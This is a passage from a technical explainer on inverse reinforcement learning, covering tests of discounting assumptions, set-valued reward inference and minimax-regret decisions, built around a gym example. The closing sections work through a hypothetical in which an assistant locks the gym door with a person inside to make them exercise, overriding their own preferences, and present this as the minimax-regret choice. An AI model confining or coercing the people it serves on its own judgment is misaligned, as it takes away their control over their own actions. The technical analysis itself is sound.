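Chan and colleagues used simulated agents because nobody knows a real person's true reward. Their hyperbolic discounter also differs from the naive agent described here, because its discounting depends on the size of the future value rather than on the delay. Their results therefore don't show that naive hyperbolic discounters are generally easier to learn from.

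### Testing the assumptions

Econometricians call a model over-identified when it has more independent equations than unknowns, as in the example of the two towns. They test such a model by checking whether any values of the unknowns satisfy all the equations, allowing for sampling error.

The gym with a known fee was a case of this. With γ fixed at 0.95, the unknown rewards affected the two choice frequencies only through a single number, x + γe, which left one equation to check the model. The test statistic is twice the gap in log-likelihood between the best exponential fit and the observed frequencies. It grows by about 0.9 per evening on average and must exceed 3.84 to reject the model at the 5% level, so twenty evenings would usually be enough to reject it.

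A naive model with a known fee and k = 1 has two unknown rewards to fit to the same two frequencies, so this test cannot check it, but data from another task can. At the second gym described earlier, where the benefits arrive a step later, the model predicts that an agent paid 5 per workout will exercise 27% of the time. If the real figure were 62%, the analyst would have to give up k = 1.

The gym agent's behaviour rules out exponential discounting only if the agent dislikes paying the fee, and some people may enjoy signing up. Passing a test is weak evidence for an assumption if an error in it wouldn't affect the equation being checked. When the analyst knew how much the agent disliked exercise, instead of the fee, the exponential model still fit perfectly. Analysts should therefore look for facts on which the rival models differ, as they did on why anyone would pay for a gym they rarely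 use.

### Keeping every reward that fits

An analyst can also make weaker assumptions and accept a set of rewards instead of one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do this for several imperfect demonstrators, without assuming any formula for their mistakes. The analyst specifies an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's expected return falls short of the best possible, and the method keeps every reward consistent with all the limits. Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set, which still contains the true reward if the limits are correct.

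They also bound the loss that any reward in the set can assign to the truly optimal policy. This loss is small if some mixture of the demonstrators is almost optimal and their declared limits are low. For some data sets the bound is arbitrarily close to zero, yet two standard methods that choose a single reward, one based on maximum entropy and one on rankings, still err by a fixed amount.

The method can exclude the true reward if the analyst sets too low a limit on how far the agent's policy falls short of the best possible. When evaluated with γ = 0.95, the gym agent's policy falls 9.3 short under the true reward. If the analyst knows the fee, a limit of 5 excludes the true reward. A limit of 10 keeps it, but also keeps rewards that make exercising worth anything from −50 to 13, a range too wide to support clear advice.

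### Decisions that hold up across the set

An assistant doesn't always need to know which reward in the set is true. Suppose it has to decide whether to lock the gym door with the agent inside, and it judges by the long-run standard with γ = 0.95. It knows the agent is naive with k = 1, but doesn't know the fee. Under every reward that fits the behaviour, exercising is worth 0.45e − 1 by this standard, where e is the unknown reward for being fit.

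If the assistant assumes only that e lies between 0 and 40, exercising is worth between −1 and 17. Locking the door could leave the agent worse off by at most 1, while leaving it open could leave the agent worse off by as much as 17. An assistant that minimizes the largest possible loss, a rule called minimax regret, therefore locks the door. This choice relies on the mild assumption that people don't dislike being fit, and it doesn't require an estimate of e. If e could be as low as −40, locking the door could leave the agent worse off by 19, and an assistant following the same rule would leave it open.

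Agreement among the rewards in the set is weak evidence if the model used to find them is wrong, though an analyst could easily mistake it for strong evidence. The rewards that fit an exponential agent with γ = 0.95 all make exercising worth −1, so they all favour leaving the door open. *Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that such agreement is guaranteed for entropy-regularised agents as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same.

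It is safer to include the rewards that fit under each model the analyst considers plausible. If the assistant isn't sure whether the agent is naive or exponential, it can combine the two sets of rewards, again with e between 0 and 40. Locking the door still loses at most 1, while leaving it open can lose 17, so the assistant can act without deciding which model is right. It must decide whose preferences count, though, because judged by the agent's preferences at the gym, exercising is worth −1 under every reward in both sets.
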